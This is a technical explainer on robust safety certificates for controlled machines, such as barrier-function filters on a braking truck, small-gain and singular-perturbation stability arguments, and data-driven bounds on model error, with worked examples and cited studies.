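They test this on the system ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = u + d, with h = x₁ − x₂, α = 1 and errors of up to 3. Without disturbance, the original controller brings the state to rest at x₁ = 1. The table compares this controller with three modified versions.

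| Extra term | Guaranteed violation at most (δ = 3) | Resting point without error | Largest δ that leaves h ≥ 0 invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ε = 1 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.225 | 11 | 11 |
| ε₀ = e⁻², λ = 2 | 0.203 | 1.43 | 8.4 |

The tunable version gives about the same guarantee as ε = 0.1 and moves the resting point by 0.43 instead of 10.

### A truck that brakes late

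In 2022 Alan and colleagues applied both versions to a real heavy truck, without a trailer, that follows another vehicle at a safe distance. The barrier function is h = D − ρ, where D is the gap between the vehicles and ρ is the required gap, which depends on both speeds. The required gap is 21.5 m when both vehicles drive at 16 m/s and 2 m when both stand still. The controller's model assumes that the truck accelerates exactly as commanded.

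In simulation with this model, the filter kept h non-negative during an emergency stop of the vehicle ahead. On the real truck, it consistently failed to do so. The truck's acceleration lagged behind the command, and the difference reached about 4 m/s², so the researchers set δ = 4.5 m/s². They then ran three trials for each of nine settings of ε₀ and λ, replaying the same recorded braking manoeuvre each time, with α = 0.1 per second. Six of the settings are listed here, with distances in metres.

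| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed lower bound on h | Smallest h measured | Extra gap at a steady 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 | 22.09 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 | 1.02 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 | −0.45 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 | 0.78 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 | 0.35 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 | −1.27 | 2.2 |

With a constant ε (λ = 0), the truck either kept roughly twice the intended gap of 25 m or had a guarantee that the paper calls nearly meaningless. At 16 m/s the vehicles touch when h = −21.5, so a proof that h stays above −202.5 does not rule out a collision. The truck drove almost identically with ε₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.25 as with ε₀ = 4 and λ = 0, but the guarantee for the first setting is 29 times tighter.

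However, a design with a better guaranteed bound can perform worse. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 improved the bound but worsened the measured result from 0.35 to −1.27. A larger λ makes the filter stricter outside the safe set and more lenient inside it, so the truck starts braking later.

Whether a small violation of the safe set matters depends on what lies just beyond its boundary. The pendulum's safe ellipse allows angles of up to 16.5 degrees, and a bound of h ≥ −0.1 raises this limit to 17.3 degrees, which probably does no harm. For the truck, a bound of h ≥ −4.4 still guarantees a gap of 17 m while both vehicles drive at 16 m/s. Once they have stopped, however, the required gap is only 2 m, and the same bound no longer excludes a collision. None of the nine settings has a bound better than −3.8, so none of the proofs excludes a collision at standstill, although the truck kept well clear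 in the trials with positive h.

In 2021, Alan and colleagues suggested solving this by applying the method to a smaller set whose enlarged version fits inside the real safe set. For the truck with ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, this means adding 4.4 m to the required gap at every speed. Engineers have long added buffers like this. The formula gives their size, but it requires δ, which the controller was meant to work without.

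### Subtracting the worst case

If δ is known, one can build it into the filter directly and require

L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −αh + |L_g h|δ.

The worst error then exactly cancels the last term, so ḣ ≥ −αh holds for the real system and the original set is robustly invariant. According to Krstic, robust barrier functions differ from input-to-state safety in that they assume a known bound on the disturbance.

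The input-to-state safe condition is the robust condition with δ replaced by |L_g h|/ε, which varies with the state. For the cart, |L_g h| = 1, so choosing ε = 1/δ makes the two conditions identical. Both then stop the cart δ/α before the line, and both let it cross by δ/α if the error is twice as large as planned. When L_g h varies, the robust filter still shifts the limit on the command by δ, even at states where the error hardly affects h. The input-to-state safe filter shifts it less at those states and accepts a violation.

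This can make the robust version conservative. For the truck, with δ = 4.5 m/s² and α = 0.1, the robust condition at a steady 16 m/s requires h ≥ 71 m, so the truck would have to stay about 93 m behind a vehicle that it could follow at 30 m with the tuned filter. A larger α would reduce the gap, but the truck would brake later and harder.

*Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports the same pattern on a four-joint excavator and a seven-joint robot arm. Under unknown disturbances, the standard filter let the joints cross their limits several times, while the robust filter kept them within the limits but far from them. The paper's method estimates the disturbance while the machine runs and corrects the constraint accordingly, so the margin only has to cover the estimation error. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier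 Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (Kim and Sloth, 2025) combines a worst-case term with an enlarged set on a polishing robot, whose contact force must stay between limits that change with the contact area.

Some designs provide a margin without using δ. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, add a reciprocal term to the barrier condition and prove invariance of the safe set under bounded disturbances of unknown size. This can work because a term such as c/h grows without limit as h approaches zero, so it eventually exceeds any bounded loss. The control command needed to satisfy the condition may also grow without limit.

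Krstic doubles the filter's correction instead. The ordinary filter minimizes the correction only at each instant, while the doubled one is optimal over the whole future for an objective that penalizes both loss of safety and departure from the original command. In the cart example with a command of 5 m/s, the doubled filter stops the cart 2.5 m before the line, and speed errors of up to 5 m/s do not push it across.

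### When no command is admissible

All of these results assume that the control can be as large as the condition requires. Suppose both vehicles in the truck example drive at 16 m/s with exactly the required gap, perhaps because another car has just cut in, and the front vehicle brakes at 10 m/s². The plain filter commands a deceleration of 5.3 m/s², the input-to-state safe filter with ε₀ = 0.5 commands 8.5 m/s², and the robust filter commands 9.8 m/s². In their 2021 simulations, Alan and colleagues limited the truck's braking to 6 m/s², and only the plain filter's command is within that limit.

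If the filter has no admissible command, it can only brake as hard as possible, and the proof no longer applies. At full braking, the truck in this state tolerates an error of about 0.7 m/s² before h turns negative. Changing α or ε cannot raise this figure, which depends only on the brakes and the shape of h. The remedy is to require a larger gap, which means choosing a smaller safe set that limited control can keep invariant, as in the previous section.

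Inside the safe set, α matters because a small α forces the system to slow down far from the boundary. Almubarak and colleagues point out that prescribing this rate can make the condition impossible to satisfy. They also note a more basic difficulty, which is that the control must appear in ḣ. It typically does not when the limit is on position, because a force changes the acceleration and not the speed directly. Kolathaya and Ames consider a robot arm that may extend at most 2 m. They take h as the remaining distance and put the condition on ḧ, which the force does affect. According to Almubarak and colleagues, such constructions tend to restrict the allowed states more than necessary and are hard to tune. The truck doesn't need one because its required gap depends on its speed, so the control appears in ḣ.

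Errors outside the control channel can also leave the filter with no command that satisfies its condition. Where L_g h = 0, an error in the control does not change ḣ, so neither modified condition is stricter there. An error outside the control channel can still lower ḣ at such a state by up to |∇h|δ, and no command can compensate for it. If L_f h + αh is smaller than this loss, the robust condition has no solution, however strong the actuators are. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) develops a design for these errors, but its certificate covers an enlarged set that grows with the disturbance, not the original set.

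## Model errors that have their own dynamics

The certificates so far compare the nominal decrease with a bound on the model error, either a constant δ or a function of the present state. Neither form fits well when the model omits a state variable, such as one that describes an actuator's gradual response, a wing's bending, or a neighbouring machine's reaction to this one. Control engineers call such omissions unmodelled dynamics. The error they cause depends on the past of the state it acts on, so it can grow along with that state.

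### Two neglected lags

Suppose a controller moves a cart to x = 0 by commanding the velocity −kx, with a gain k > 0. If the motor responds instantly, the cart follows ẋ = −kx and converges for every k. With V = x², the margin is k|x|, so an error of at most δ leaves the cart within δ/k of the target. In this model, a higher gain is always better.

In the real cart, the command passes through two lags of time τ, one in the electronics and one in the motor:

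τv̇₁ = −kx − v₁, τv̇₂ = v₁ − v₂, ẋ = v₂.

This system has solutions proportional to e^{st}, where τ²s³ + 2τs² + s + k = 0. By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, all solutions decay if and only if k < 2/τ. For τ = 0.1 s the limit is 20 per second. At k = 25 the cart swings back and forth about twice a second, and the swings double in size every 1.5 seconds.

The model error is d = v₂ + kx, the difference between the real speed and the commanded one. As long as the cart has stayed within R of the target, v₂ lies between −kR and kR, so |d| can be as large as 2kR. The margin at x = R is kR, so a certificate that uses only this bound on |d| fails for every gain, however short the lags are. A bound proportional to |x| also fails, because the cart is still moving when it passes x = 0 and d is therefore not zero there.

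We get further by using the speed of the lags. Once its starting value has died out, the output of a lag differs from its input by at most τ times the fastest rate at which the input changes. For the two lags together this gives |d| ≤ 2τk·max|ẋ|. The real speed v₂ never exceeds k·max|x| for long, so

|d| ≤ 2τk²·max|x|.

In the other direction, ẋ = −kx + d brings the state within max|d|/k of the target. Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the bound on |x| by 2τk. If 2τk < 1, the bound keeps shrinking and the cart converges. This proves stability for k < 1/(2τ), which is a quarter of the true limit.

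### The small-gain theorem

Zhong-Ping Jiang, Andrew Teel and Laurent Praly turned this kind of argument into a general theorem in 1994. Take two ISS subsystems with states x and z, each of which acts as a disturbance on the other, and let d be an outside disturbance:

|x(t)| ≤ β₁(|x(0)|, t) + γ₁(max|z|) + σ₁(‖d‖),
|z(t)| ≤ β₂(|z(0)|, t) + γ₂(max|x|) + σ₂(‖d‖).

The maxima run over the time from 0 to t. In the form that Mironchenko (2024) gives in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, the theorem requires a class K∞ function ρ such that

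(id + ρ)∘γ₁∘(id + ρ)∘γ₂(r) < r for every r > 0,

where id is the identity function and ∘ means applying one function after another. The combined system is then ISS with respect to d.

If the gains are linear, γ₁(r) = ar and γ₂(r) = br, the condition is simply ab < 1, and the proof is short. Let X and Z be the largest values of |x| and |z| up to time t, and let g be the larger of the two terms that come from d. Write B₁ and B₂ for the values of β₁ and β₂ at time zero. Then X ≤ B₁ + aZ + g and Z ≤ B₂ + bX + g. Putting the second inequality into the first gives

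X ≤ (B₁ + aB₂ + (1 + a)g)/(1 − ab).

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so x stays bounded forever, and so does z by the same argument.

For the final distance, we restart both estimates at time t/2. The states are bounded there, so the β terms vanish as t grows. If x∞ and z∞ are the distances within which the two states eventually stay, then x∞ ≤ az∞ + g and z∞ ≤ bx∞ + g, and therefore

x∞ ≤ (1 + a)g/(1 − ab).

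The combined system is thus stable without disturbance and has an asymptotic gain, so it is ISS by Sontag and Wang's 1996 theorem.

A two-variable example shows how sharp the condition is:

ẋ = −x + z, ż = −z + kx.

The gain from z to x is 1 and the gain from x to z is |k|, so the theorem proves stability for |k| < 1. The eigenvalues are −1 ± √k, so for positive k the system is stable exactly when k < 1, and the condition cannot be improved. If each equation also has an error of at most δ, the final distance is at most 2δ/(1 − k), and constant errors can attain this bound. The bound is 4δ for k = 0.5, 20δ for k = 0.9 and 200δ for k = 0.99, so a loop with k just below 1 is stable but tolerates very little further error.

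For negative k, both eigenvalues have real part −1, so the loop is stable even at k = −100, where the theorem does not apply. A gain measures only the size of a response, not its sign, so the systems with k = 100 and k = −100 have the same gains. Since the first is unstable, any test that uses only gains has to reject both. To accept the second, we would have to know that z counteracts x.

The function ρ in the condition requires the composed gain to stay below the identity by a growing margin. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, show that this is necessary. Their example, with absolute values added here so that it also covers negative states, is

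ẋ = −x + z(1 − e^{−|z|}) + d, ż = −z + x(1 − e^{−|x|}) + d.

Both gains are r(1 − e^{−r}), which is less than r for every r > 0, but the difference re^{−r} tends to zero as r grows. A constant d = 0.00046 is enough to drive both states to infinity from x = z = 10. Dashkovskiy and colleagues note in their 2011 review that the extra margin is unnecessary if each subsystem's estimate uses the largest of its terms instead of their sum. The gains then have to be larger, because the maximum of two terms can be as small as half their sum.

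### Systems in series

If z acts on x but x does not act on z, there is no loop, one of the two gains is zero, and the condition always holds. ISS systems in series are therefore ISS whatever their gains. Sontag proves this by adding ISS-Lyapunov functions. Let x drive z and let d drive x. One chooses the functions so that

V̇₁ ≤ θ(|x|) − α(|z|), V̇₂ ≤ σ(|d|) − 2θ(|x|).

The sum W = V₁ + V₂ then satisfies Ẇ ≤ σ(|d|) − θ(|x|) − α(|z|). Half of the decrease in V₂ offsets the effect of x on z.

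For V₁ + V₂ to be an ISS Lyapunov function, the decrease in V₂ must offset the x term in the bound on V̇₁, which can require a steeper V₂. For ż = −z + x² and ẋ = −x + d, the function V₁ = z²/2 gives V̇₁ ≤ −z²/2 + x⁴/2. With V₂ = x², the decrease is proportional to x² and cannot offset x⁴/2 for large x. With V₂ = x⁴/2, we get V̇₂ ≤ −x⁴ + (27/16)d⁴, so V̇₁ + V̇₂ ≤ −z²/2 − x⁴/2 + (27/16)d⁴.

If d depends on z instead of being an outside disturbance, W still decreases as long as σ(|d|) stays below a fixed fraction of α(|z|). In the example, this condition allows d = c√|z| for c up to 0.73. The small-gain theorem gives c < 1, which is the true limit.

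Replacing ISS by convergence without disturbance breaks the result. Mironchenko's example is

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂x₁², ẋ₂ = −x₂.

The solution of each equation converges if the other variable is zero, and x₂ decays exponentially whatever x₁ does. But every trajectory that starts at positive values with x₁x₂ > 2 reaches infinity in finite time, which is 0.35 time units from x₁ = x₂ = 2. An engineer who verified the first subsystem with x₂ set to zero would have missed this.

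### Networks and separately verified models

In a large system with many subsystems, each may influence several others. If there are no closed cycles of influence, the series result applies repeatedly. If there are cycles, *A Unified Stability Analysis Approach for a Class of Interconnected System* (2015) describes the cyclic condition, which requires the composition of the gains along every closed cycle to be smaller than the identity. For two subsystems, this is the small-gain condition.

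The cyclic condition applies to estimates that use the largest of the neighbours' effects, not their sum. Suppose three subsystems each follow ẋᵢ = −xᵢ plus 0.6 times the sum of the other two states. The product of the 0.6 gains is 0.36 along each cycle of two and 0.216 along each cycle of three, yet if all three states are equal, each follows ẋ = 0.2x and grows. Two effects of 0.6 can add up to 1.2, so the gains in the largest-effect form are 1.2 and the condition correctly fails. For sums of linear gains, Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth arrange the gains in a matrix and require all its eigenvalues to be less than 1 in magnitude. In this example the largest is 1.2, so their condition also fails.

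If the condition holds, the proof also provides a Lyapunov function V for the whole network. We find positive numbers sᵢ such that each sᵢ exceeds the sum, over the neighbours j of subsystem i, of sⱼ times the gain from j to i. Then V is the largest of the ratios Vᵢ/sᵢ. In the two-variable example with k = 0.64, we can take s = (1, 0.8), V₁ = |x| and V₂ = |z|. The sublevel sets of V are the boxes |x| ≤ c, |z| ≤ 0.8c, and on their faces the state moves inward at a speed of at least 0.16c. This gives the whole network a decrease margin, which we can compare with any remaining error in the usual way.

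Separate teams can verify their own subsystems and exchange only gains. If a team later replaces its subsystem with one that has different equations, the certificate for the network remains valid as long as the new gains are no larger. A neglected subsystem is one more node in the network, so we need to know how strongly it responds to the other subsystems and how strongly it affects them, but not its equations.

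Adding a component is riskier because it creates new cycles. If every subsystem influences every other with the same linear gain, two subsystems tolerate any gain below 1, while ten tolerate only gains below 1/9. Ten subsystems with gains of 0.2 can therefore be unstable together even though every pair is stable.

Overestimates of gain also multiply around a cycle. In the second section, a poorly chosen quadratic V overstated a worst-case distance by a factor of about 50. If two teams each overstate their gain by that much, the composed gain is too large by a factor of about 2,500, and the theorem applies only if the coupling is about 2,500 times weaker than it needs to be.

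Subsystem certificates often hold only on a region, and the 2011 review gives a version of the condition for this case. It requires the gains to be small enough only up to a given size. Take ẋ = −x + z and ż = −z + x³, with an additional error of at most δ in each equation. The composed gain r³ is below r only for r < 1. A box |x| ≤ r, |z| ≤ w is invariant if w + δ ≤ r and r³ + δ ≤ w, and a suitable w exists if and only if

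r − r³ ≥ 2δ.

This is the curve from the cubic example in the second section, but the tolerance threshold is now half as large, δ ≈ 0.192, because both equations contain an error. Above this threshold, constant errors drive the state from the target to infinity.

### When a fast part can be dropped

Engineers usually leave out a subsystem because it is fast. Singular perturbation theory studies when this is justified. It writes the real system as

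ẋ = f(x, z), εż = g(x, z),

where a small ε means that z moves much faster than x. If x stood still, z would settle at some value h(x). The reduced model ẋ = f(x, h(x)) assumes that z is always there. The model error comes from the deviation y = z − h(x).

This error has two parts. At the start, z may be far from h(x), but an initial deviation decays within a few multiples of ε and moves x by an amount proportional to ε. Afterwards, z trails behind h(x) because x keeps moving, and the deviation is again proportional to ε. To find the largest allowed ε, suppose that x²/2 and y²/2 satisfy

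d(x²/2)/dt ≤ −a₁x² + b₁|x||y|,
d(y²/2)/dt ≤ −(a₂/ε − c)y² + b₂|x||y|.

The first line gives a gain of b₁/a₁ from y to x, and the second a gain of b₂/(a₂/ε − c) from x to y. Their product is below 1 if

ε < a₁a₂/(a₁c + b₁b₂).

In *Quadratic-type Lyapunov functions for singularly perturbed systems*, Saberi and Khalil (1984) construct a Lyapunov function as a weighted sum of one for the reduced model and one for the fast part, and use it to estimate the largest ε. The best weights give the same formula.

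The system ẋ = x + z is unstable without control. An actuator with lag τ should supply z = −2x, so τż = −2x − z. The reduced model, which ignores the lag, is ẋ = −x. With y = z + 2x, the constants are a₁ = b₁ = a₂ = 1 and b₂ = c = 2, and the formula allows τ < 0.25. The full system is stable for τ < 1. Part of the difference arises because the formula ignores the signs of the xy terms. These terms cancel in the derivative of (2/3)(x²/2) + (1/3)(y²/2), which proves stability for τ < 0.5. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) describes singular perturbation bounds as very general but potentially very conservative. The general method also works for nonlinear systems.

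The fast part must also settle quickly. If we replace the cart's two lags with a flexible mode, τ²v̈ + 2ζτv̇ + v = −kx with ẋ = v, the stability limit becomes k < 2ζ/τ, where ζ measures damping. Two equal lags correspond to ζ = 1. A metal structure with the same τ and ζ = 0.01 allows only a hundredth of the gain. In the earlier formula, weak damping appears as a small a₂.

The reduced model needs a margin too. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2024), in *On Fixed-Time Stability for a Class of Singularly Perturbed Systems*, point out that convergence of the reduced model and of the fast part does not in general imply convergence of the whole, and they add conditions on the terms that couple the two. Consider a mass with cubic friction whose spring force comes from an actuator:

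q̈ = z − q̇³, εż = −q − z.

The reduced model, q̈ = −q − q̇³, converges to the target from every initial state, and z settles exponentially if q is held fixed. But the delayed spring force acts approximately like a negative friction εq̇, which is stronger than the cubic friction near the target. The target is therefore unstable for every ε > 0, and the mass ends up oscillating with an amplitude of about 1.15√ε, or 0.115 for ε = 0.01. The system ẋ = −x³ in the second section failed for the same reason.

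For discrete time, Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory*, give an explicit limit. Let x⁺ = x + εS(x, z), and let z move towards an equilibrium that depends on x. At each step the fast part retains at most a fraction q of its distance from that equilibrium, and the reduced model with ε = 1 shrinks distances by at least a fraction m. The convergence proof holds for

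ε < m(1 − q)/(ℓL(m + r)), with ε < 1,

where ℓ says how far the fast equilibrium moves per unit change in x, L how strongly the slow update reacts to z, and r how strongly the reduced update reacts to x.

As a test, let a controller correct x using a smoothed measurement z, with x⁺ = x − εz/2 and z⁺ = 0.9z + 0.1x. Then q = 0.9, m = L = r = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, so the formula's limit on ε is 0.1. The actual system converges for every ε below 2, so the formula is conservative by a factor of 20 here, but it requires only five numbers about the two parts.

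Safety certificates also need a buffer against neglected fast parts. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Safe Control of Feedback-Interconnected Systems via Singular Perturbations*, start from a barrier function h for the reduced model that satisfies the barrier condition with a margin η > 0 to spare. They prove that, for all ε below some threshold, the set

h(x) ≥ U(y)

is invariant for the full system, where U is a Lyapunov function for the fast part's deviation y. This set is smaller than the original safe set. A state on the boundary h = 0 belongs to it only if y = 0, because a motor that is still pushing outward would carry the state across the boundary before the controller could reverse it.

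One application is a robot arm with two joints, where the neglected variables are the motor currents and the motor inductance plays the role of ε. The safety filter uses only the mechanical equations. In the other application, the fast dynamics are in the controller. An iterative algorithm solves the filter's optimization problem while the plant moves, so the command is always slightly out of date. The same theorem applies if the algorithm converges fast enough compared with the plant.

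## Estimating the bound on model error from data

Every certificate so far takes either the error bound δ or a gain as given. In practice, engineers have to estimate these from measurements. They can put the real system in state x, record its velocity and subtract the model's prediction to get the error d(x) at that state, up to measurement noise. This gives the error only at the measured states, but the proof needs a bound at every state in the region. Samari, Abate and colleagues note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) that the mismatch between a learned model and the true dynamics remains difficult to quantify. Each method of bounding the error at unmeasured states relies on an assumption, which determines whether the bound is certain, holds with a stated probability, or holds only on average.

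### Lipschitz constants and the cost of covering

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. If the model error has Lipschitz constant L and every state in the region lies within r of a measured state xᵢ, then

δ = maxᵢ |d(xᵢ)| + Lr

bounds the error on the whole region. Noise of size at most ν adds ν. If L is correct, this bound is certain. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses Lipschitz continuity to compute barrier functions directly from recorded one-step transitions, assuming that an upper bound on L is known.

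Suppose that the decrease margin is 0.1 throughout the region and L = 10. Even if the model matches every measurement exactly, the error can reach 0.1 at a distance of 0.01 from the nearest measured state. Each measurement therefore covers a cell of half-width 0.01, and a box with sides of length 1 needs 50 measurements along each axis. That makes 2,500 in two dimensions and about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ in six, which would take six months at a thousand measurements per second. (This count measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. With straight-line distance the corners of a cell are farther from its centre, and six dimensions need about 3.5 × 10¹² measurements.)

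| State variables | L = 10, measured error 0 | L = 10, measured error 0.05 | L = 1, measured error 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 100 million | 625 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 15,625 |

L here describes the model error, not the system. If a model gets the slopes of the dynamics right, its error varies slowly, and the last column shows how much this reduces the number of points needed. In continuous time, an invariance proof needs the bound only on the boundary of the set, but for the six-dimensional box that still requires about 3.8 × 10⁹ points.

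Random sampling also requires many more samples as the number of state variables grows. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives a bound for N random samples whose uncertainty shrinks as N^(−1/(n+2)) for n state variables, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples in two dimensions and 256 times as many in six. Samari and colleagues note that sampling on a grid requires starting the system at every grid point, so grid sampling mainly suits simulators.

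The Lipschitz assumption also excludes some ordinary errors. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) studies learned models that leave out a rare event, such as hitting a wall. In its example, leaving out the wall causes an error of 4.2. The coverage certificate rules out an error that large only if the system and the model both have Lipschitz constants of at most 1.80. A wall makes the system's dynamics discontinuous, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

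### Set-membership identification

If engineers know the form of the equations, they need far fewer measurements. Set-membership identification assumes a form with unknown parameters θ and a bound ν on the noise, and keeps every parameter value that is consistent with all the data. For a model θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of known functions of the state, these are the values with

|yᵢ − θ·φ(xᵢ)| ≤ ν for every measurement yᵢ.

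If the model uses the parameter value θ̂, the error bound is the largest |(θ − θ̂)·φ(x)| over all θ still consistent with the data and all states x in the region. If the noise disturbs the system itself and not just the sensor, the noise bound ν has to be added to this error bound.

Suppose x⁺ = ax + w, where a is unknown and |w| ≤ 0.1. If the state moves from 1 to 0.87 in one step, a is between 0.77 and 0.97. If another step takes it from −2 to −1.52, a is between 0.71 and 0.81. Both observations together therefore put a between 0.77 and 0.81. If the model uses a = 0.79, its total error, including w, is at most 0.02 · 3 + 0.1 = 0.16 for |x| ≤ 3.

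Schoellig and colleagues describe the same conversion for linear models with many variables. The error set W must contain the total error from every combination of matrix error, allowed state, allowed input and disturbance. A tube-based controller can then use W. The conversion loses some precision. Treating the error of 0.16 as an arbitrary disturbance gives a final distance of 0.76 from the target, while keeping the interval for a gives 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53.

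The bound is certain to hold if the form of the equations and the noise bound are both right. Suppose that the true a is 0.8 but one disturbance reaches 0.11, above the assumed limit of 0.1. A step from 2 to 1.71 then leaves a between 0.805 and 0.905, and the combined interval shrinks to 0.805–0.81, which is narrow but excludes the true value. A larger violation would leave no value of a consistent with the data, which would at least show that an assumption is false.

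The method also works without a parametric form. One can keep every function that has Lipschitz constant L and passes within ν of the data. At each state x, the values of these functions lie between the largest yᵢ − ν − L|x − xᵢ| and the smallest yᵢ + ν + L|x − xᵢ|. This interval is wide far from the data, so the samples must again cover the state space densely to give a tight bound.

### Gaussian-process confidence bounds

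A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the function's values at two states are correlated, and the usual kernel makes this correlation fade over a chosen length scale. From N noisy measurements, the process computes an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which is small near the data and grows away from them. The error bound for one component of the dynamics is

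|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η s(x), with η = B + √(ln det(I + K/ν²) + 2 ln(1/p)).

K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured states, and ν is now the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. B is an assumed upper bound on the norm of f in the kernel's function space. This norm measures how large and how rough f is.

With probability at least 1 − p, the inequality holds at all states in the region at once. This probability is over the noise in a single data set, so the chance that the inequality fails does not grow with the length of the run. A separate 99.9% guarantee for each step would be much weaker. If the failures were independent, the chance of 1,000 steps without one would be only 37%.

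For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, B = 1, ν = 0.1 and p = 0.001, one measurement gives a bound of 0.53 at the measured state, and a hundred measurements there reduce it to 0.058. One length scale away, the formula still gives 4.6 after the hundred measurements, which is weaker than the limit |f| ≤ 1 that follows from B = 1 alone. The measurements therefore have to be spread over the whole region, with a spacing that depends on the length scale.

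*Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems Within Prescribed Safe Sets* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, 2026) uses this bound to make any two trajectories of a partly unknown system converge to each other while both stay in a safe set. An earlier design bounded the model error separately on each trajectory, which leaves a fixed residual distance between them. But both trajectories have the same error function e, so their errors differ by at most Lₑ|x − x′|, which goes to zero as the trajectories converge. The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so the same data also give Lₑ, which is valid whenever the bound on the error itself is.

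The design was tested in simulation on two systems with two variables each, using 1,500 noisy samples and a stated confidence of at least 0.998. On a Van der Pol oscillator with a five-lobed safe set, two trajectories stayed in the certified set and the distance between them decayed to zero. The design took 19 seconds to compute. A neural-network design took about 21 minutes to train, and its stability conditions failed on about a third of the test samples. On a Lotka–Volterra system, two trajectories with slightly different commands ended up a small distance apart, as the theorem allows.

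With the gains chosen for the oscillator, the invariance condition is strict and can hold only if the error bound is at most about 0.019. Sangeerth and colleagues repeated the learning step on 200 independent data sets and saw no violation of the error bounds. At a failure probability of 0.002 one would expect 0.4 violations, so this test would have exposed a bound that often fails but cannot confirm that probability. They estimated B from the simulation model's equations, which the method treats as unknown and which an engineer with a real machine doesn't have.

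### Conformal prediction and other sampling guarantees

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about smoothness. It requires n calibration episodes that are exchangeable with the next one, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 episodes is equally likely. For each episode we record a score, such as the largest model error that occurred in it. We then sort the scores and take as δ the one with rank

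r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − β)⌉,

where ⌈·⌉ rounds up. The next episode's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so it exceeds δ with probability at most β. With 99 episodes and β = 0.05, δ is the 95th smallest score. For β = 0.001 the rank would be 100, which is more than the number of scores, so 99 episodes give no bound. At least 999 are necessary.

This guarantee holds on average over episodes like those in the sample. If β = 0.05 and 4% of a vehicle's trips are on ice, the bound may fail on every icy trip. Samari and colleagues mention variants whose guarantee is conditional on the calibration data, but these still average over new episodes.

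Wu, Cao and Cao (2026), in *Input-to-State Stability Certification via Projection Residuals for Koopman Learning Control*, apply the method to machines that repeat a task and correct their input after each trial. Their Koopman model describes a nonlinear system by linear equations for a longer list of functions of the state. They treat the tracking error as the state of a system whose time step is one trial, and prove that it satisfies

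|E_k| ≤ λᵏ|E₀| + w̄/(1 − λ),

where λ < 1 is the fraction of the error that the update keeps. The budget w̄ combines the conformal bound on the prediction error with terms for errors in the identified model, for corrections that the actuators cannot produce, and for changes after calibration.

The experiments used 120,000 calibration episodes for each of three simulated systems and a confidence of 96% for the conformal part. The conformal bound made up 0.330 of a total budget of 0.588 for a Duffing oscillator, whose certified final error was 1.110, and only 0.111 of 0.402 for a servo. Much of the certified error therefore comes from allowances that the calibration episodes do not determine.

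In a separate closed-loop run, the certified band for the final error was 0.178. The actual error entered that band at the fourth trial and stayed below 0.111 afterward. With the prediction error set to zero in the certificate, the certified band for the same controller was 0.0001, and the trajectory violated it.

Wu and colleagues also argue that, besides predicting accurately, a model needs an input that affects the output strongly enough for the controller to make corrections. Their procedure rejects a model whose input has too weak an effect. But the model it rejected in the test was also the least accurate, with a prediction error of 0.118 against 0.002 to 0.020 for the others, so the test does not separate the effect of a weak input from that of poor prediction.

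One can also test the decrease condition on sampled trajectories. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, learn a Lyapunov function for the velocity controller of a UR5e robot arm and count how often the condition fails on m test trajectories. With probability 1 − p, the true failure rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln(1/p)/(2m)). For p = 0.001 and 1,000 trajectories without a failure, this gives 5.9%, while a bound specific to the case of no failures gives 0.7%. The rate applies to trajectories whose initial states come from the same distribution as those of the test trajectories. A small failure rate does not establish invariance, because the state may leave the set where the condition fails.

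The scenario approach has the same limitation. It finds a certificate that satisfies the conditions at randomly sampled states, and then bounds the fraction ε of states where they may fail. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) requires every condition to hold with a slack of Lε^(1/n), which makes the certificate valid for the whole system with the stated confidence. For a slack of 0.1 and L = 10, ε is 10⁻⁴ in two dimensions and 10⁻¹² in six. The number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε, so for a fixed slack it grows exponentially with dimension, as it does when covering the state space.

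### Why the argument is not circular

An error bound estimated from data holds only in the region where the data were taken, and the proof that the state stays in that region relies on the bound. The exit argument from the first section avoids this circularity if the steps are done in order. The first step is to choose a region D, take measurements throughout it, and compute a δ that bounds the model error at every state in D. The second is to look for a set S inside D on whose boundary the decrease margin is at least δ.

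The bound on d holds throughout D regardless of where any trajectory goes, so it still holds when a trajectory would leave S. In discrete time, the argument is by induction. If the current state is in S, the bound applies to the step from that state, and the next state is also in S.

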